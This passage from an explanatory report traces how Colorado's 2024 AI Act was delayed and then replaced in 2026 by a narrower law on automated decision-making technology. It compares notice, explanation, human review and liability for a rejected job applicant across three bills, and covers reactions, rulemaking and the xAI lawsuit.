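Rodriguez had lost the same deal and also blamed the technology industry, but he thought a delay was the best way "to build on the progress we've made". He also had a practical reason to accept one, since the session could not end until legislators settled the AI question. Carter asked for "breathing room" and said legislators should not rush. Loren Furman, who led the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, thanked Rodriguez for not "pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process". She later told Governing that a few days was not enough time to settle "a pretty complex legal situation", because companies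 had to consult their lawyers.

Furman's argument was strong as applied to the proposed liability rule, which could have changed who paid in lawsuits over biased software. Negotiators were still altering that rule on the fifth day of the session. The argument was a weaker reason to delay the 2024 law, because companies had known its text for fifteen months. The delay applied to that law, so Titone could reasonably object that companies had gained time without agreeing to anything.

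### Titone's later account

In September Titone told Governing that the negotiators had also struggled to agree on which "automated decision-making" systems the law should cover. Under the Sunshine Act, a wider definition would have meant more notices and more products for which a developer might be liable. Titone said the two sides had been "very close in wordsmithing the definitions" and in working out liability, until the largest companies said any liability was "a nonstarter".

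She distinguished these companies from smaller, venture-backed firms founded in Colorado, which she said had been open to accepting some liability if they made a faulty product that caused harm. This was more precise than her August speech, and it suggests that the industry was divided. *The cost of delaying Colorado's AI Act* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that she named Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce among the companies that had pressed legislators to oppose the bill. Simon cites an Axios count of about 150 lobbyists, hired by more than a hundred companies and organisations to influence the bill.

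Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had followed the negotiations, agreed with Titone that liability had been a major obstacle and that some participants had not wanted a compromise. Saunders instead blamed the process, which she said had left out "established innovators and frontline sectors using AI".

Titone also thought national politics had weakened the state's position. After Congress dropped the ten-year ban, the White House proposed withholding some AI funding from states with "overly burdensome" rules. She said large companies had little reason to negotiate with Colorado when "they have the president of the United States behind them". She expected AI to become harder to regulate as it spread and the companies opposing regulation grew more powerful.

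Furman hoped for an agreement before the new date in June. If legislators could not reach one in the 2026 session, she said, they could extend the date again.

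## 2026: the law is replaced

The agreement that Furman hoped for came from outside the legislature. After the special session, Polis brought together technology, business, labour and legal leaders in the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, as the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended. Furman was a member. The group negotiated for about six months, mostly in private. In March 2026 it released a complete draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), which would repeal the 2024 law and replace it with a narrower one.

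In April, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 law in court, with the US Justice Department on its side. Weiser agreed the same month to suspend enforcement, according to Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). The draft had come out a month earlier, so the lawsuit could not have shaped its terms, but the suit weakened the position of anyone who wanted a stricter law. In 2025 Titone had counted on a fixed start date to make companies negotiate, but they now had much less reason to fear the date, which had moved to 30 June.

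President Trump had also signed an executive order in 2025 against "excessive state regulation" of AI. California, Texas and Utah kept making their own rules, but Rodriguez told a Senate committee that his new bill was a response to an administration that had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI".

He introduced that bill, Senate Bill 26-189, on Friday 1 May, twelve days before the session was due to end. The Senate passed it 34–1 on 7 May and the House 57–6 on 9 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

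The bill was almost identical to the working group's draft. The main change was to the right to cure. The draft had given companies up to 90 days to fix a violation, which Rodriguez called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill cut the period to 60 days and ended the right in 2030.

### Titone's part

Titone had been a prime sponsor of the 2024 law and of both attempts to rewrite it in 2025, though she withdrew from the second. She was not a prime sponsor of the 2026 bill. Rodriguez and the Senate president, James Coleman, carried it in the Senate, and Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon did so in the House.

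Titone supported the bill from the day it was introduced. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as introduced on 1 May, lists only Titone and Mark Baisley besides the prime sponsors. Baisley was the Republican who had proposed a simple repeal in August. The signed *Senate Bill 26-189* still lists Titone directly after Duran and Bacon. By then Manny Rutinel had added his name, as had three Democrats who had backed the rival bill in August: Michael Carter, Judy Amabile and William Lindstedt, who was now a senator.

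On 8 May Titone seconded the motion to send the bill from the House Appropriations Committee to the full House. She voted for the motion, which passed 10–1 (Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026)). The next day she voted for final passage (FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026)). That day she also voted with the 50–13 majority on a procedural motion labelled only "PERM" in the official record.

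Her reasons are harder to establish. The press release on the House vote, Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), quotes Bacon and Duran but not Titone. The reports of the bill's passage by The Colorado Sun (2026) and TSS Colorado do not quote her either, although both include another Democrat's criticism of the bill. Her votes show that she accepted the replacement, but not whether she thought it was a good law or only the best one available.

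Titone's campaign for state treasurer ended in March, and her last term in the House ends in January 2027, just as the new law takes effect.

### One job applicant under three bills

Suppose an employer uses software to score job applications and turns down someone with a low score. The table compares what would happen under the 2024 law, the Sunshine Act as Titone and Rodriguez introduced it in August 2025, and the 2026 law.

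| | 2024 law | Sunshine Act as introduced | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice before the decision** | That the employer is using the system, what it is for and whom to contact | The software's name, version and maker, and the stage at which the employer will use it | That the employer uses such software, and how to find out more; a public notice is enough |
| **Explanation after the rejection** | The main reasons, the software's contribution and the data it used | The types and sources of personal data, and the twenty characteristics that most influenced the result | The software's role; on request, its name, version and maker, and the types and sources of data |
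| **Correction** | Wrong personal data | Inaccurate personal data | Inaccurate personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| **Review by a human** | Yes, where technically feasible | No | Yes, where commercially reasonable |
| **Employer's other duties** | Reasonable care against discrimination; for larger employers, a risk programme and yearly assessments | No preventive duties | Records, for three years |
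| **Software maker's duties** | Reasonable care; details of training data, limitations and bias testing | An account of the legal risks and what it did to reduce them | Intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and instructions |
| **Liability** | The attorney general can seek fines; other laws govern private lawsuits | Employer and maker each liable for the whole harm, unless the maker proves misuse and precautions | Employer and maker each liable for their own share, and the maker only for intended uses |

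The 2026 law replaces the term "high-risk AI system" with "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT. ADMT is technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. The main duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

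A score that moves an applicant down the employer's list would meet that test, but a tool that only summarises résumés for a recruiter would not. The 2024 law's test was slightly easier to meet, because the output only had to be capable of changing the outcome. The new law also drops legal services from the list of consequential decisions and excludes fraud prevention, which the bankers had worried about in 2025. It exempts much of what hospitals and insurers do, but not their hiring.

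The applicant would learn less than under either earlier text. The employer could meet its duty to warn people in advance by posting a prominent notice on its careers page. After a rejection, it would have thirty days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. But unlike the 2024 law, the act does not expressly require the employer to give its reasons.

Bacon said in the House Democrats' release that people who lose a job or a home this way "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". The text does not clearly entitle them to the criteria. It provides the "principal factors" behind the output to the human reviewer, and leaves the attorney general to settle the details of the explanation by rule.

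The right to a human review changed more than any other protection across the three texts. The 2024 law included it, Titone's Sunshine Act dropped it, and the 2026 law restored it with a much fuller definition. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant available evidence, and not simply defer to the software. But the employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which would make it easier to refuse one than under the 2024 law. An employer that turned away ten thousand applicants could argue that reviewing each case would cost too much, even though it was technically feasible.

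The replacement law drops nearly all the preventive duties. Employers do not have to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme or assess their systems, and software makers do not have to tell customers how they tested for bias. The attorney general's office can still investigate a suspicious dismissal, the remedy Titone stressed in 2024, but it may have no impact assessment to examine. However, Titone had already been willing to trade away most of these duties in both of her 2025 bills.

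In exchange, Titone had wanted the companies that make the software to be held responsible, and she got part of what she wanted. The 2026 law states that developers as well as deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws when software influences a decision. The applicant could therefore sue both companies under those laws, but not under the new act.

The 2026 law differs from the Sunshine Act in who pays damages. If a court awarded the applicant $100,000 and found the software maker 60% at fault and the employer 40%, joint and several liability under the Sunshine Act would have let her collect the full amount from either company. Under the 2026 law, the maker would normally owe $60,000 and the employer $40,000, and if the maker had gone bankrupt, she would lose its share. The maker would owe nothing if the employer had used the product in a way the maker had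 not intended, marketed or agreed to. The Sunshine Act would have required the maker to prove misuse, whereas the new law makes intended use a condition of the maker's liability.

Another clause helps small employers by voiding any contract term that would make one company cover liability for the other's part in the discrimination, with an exception for developers whose customers misuse the product. A large vendor therefore cannot use its standard contract to pass its share of the damages to a small customer. This partly answers Titone's 2025 complaint that state law put responsibility on the wrong company.

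### How the two sides judged the result

Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun that "everybody lost and everybody won." In committee, he said he was "not happy" that the bill was less comprehensive and blamed the money that technology companies had spent on lobbying. He said legislators could have "built us our own ballroom" with that money. He described the bill as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". It does not require testing, but it includes rights to correction and human review. When Polis signed it, Rodriguez said that with the 2024 law he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)).

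Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted for the bill because he thought some regulation was better than none, but said it did "nowhere near enough". He wanted people to be able to sue companies directly instead of depending on the attorney general. He also objected that so much of the debate had been about keeping Colorado competitive, because he thought the industry was more interested in helping employers cut jobs than in creating them. He told the House, "We will be back next year," according to TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*.

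The unions spoke more warmly of the bill after it passed than before. Kjersten Forseth, the legislative director of the Colorado AFL-CIO, called it "a good first step" and welcomed "a path to hold developers accountable". She was speaking for the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labour and consumer groups. A few days earlier Dennis Dougherty, the AFL-CIO's executive director in Colorado, had told a House committee that the bill "may be the best we can do right now" but did not properly protect workers and should not be a model for other states. The two statements are compatible, since the bill gave the coalition something on liability but dropped the duties to look for discrimination in advance.

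The AFL-CIO and several other groups had asked the sponsors to remove the right to cure, arguing that it would stop the state from holding bad actors to account. That argument goes too far, because the attorney general does not have to offer a cure period to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, or where no cure is possible. But the 60-day cure period could still let a company escape penalties for a first violation, and correcting a notice later does little for someone who has already lost a job.

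Business groups were satisfied but not enthusiastic. Kim Brown Wilmsen, who chairs the board of the Colorado Technology Association, said the bill was "more workable than 205" and better reflected the difference between developers and deployers. The association's president, Brittany Morris Saunders, who had opposed Rodriguez's revision a year earlier, called the new law "meaningful progress". Furman credited the working group and said it showed what could happen "when you put the right people in the room". Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, another member of the group, said every side had made concessions and warned legislators that changes could upset the balance.

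That warning helps explain why the bill moved so quickly. Legislators received a settlement that both business and consumer representatives had already accepted, so anyone who reopened one clause risked losing the rest. In August 2025, Titone and Rodriguez tried to reach such a settlement in a few days during a session. The working group took six months, and liability was again part of the bargain. The companies accepted some liability once each would pay only for its own fault.

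### The rules and the lawsuit since May

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on the explanations that companies must give and on correction and human review. Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that they covered what an employer must tell a rejected applicant, who is qualified to carry out the human review and which records the employer must keep. The office also asked the public which of two tests it should use to decide when the law applies to a tool. According to Fisher Phillips, the choice would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

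The Colorado Attorney General's office had planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It released the revision on 6 October, ahead of the public hearing on 26 October. In the cover letter, the office promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

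Companies again asked for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the promise would not bind the office later and did not define such violations. He asked that the rules apply no earlier than twelve months after their final publication, or that companies get a grace period or staged deadlines. Technology and banking groups made similar requests at the hearing (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay together asked for stronger rules.

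The companies had a fair point about the details, because they could not build a compliant review process around rules that were still changing. But the legislature wrote the 1 January date into the act itself, so a later date for the rules would not postpone the basic duties to give notice, explain a rejection and offer a review.

Another reason enforcement may be light at first is that only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the act provides little money for it. The attorney general's department got $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, on the assumption that it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

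The xAI lawsuit continued after the law it challenged was replaced. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the suit was ongoing and described enforcement as suspended. But Weiser had agreed to that suspension in April, before the 2024 law was replaced, and his office has since prepared to apply the new law. On 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, still told companies to expect the Colorado law to take effect on 1 January, the same day as California's new rules on automated decisions.
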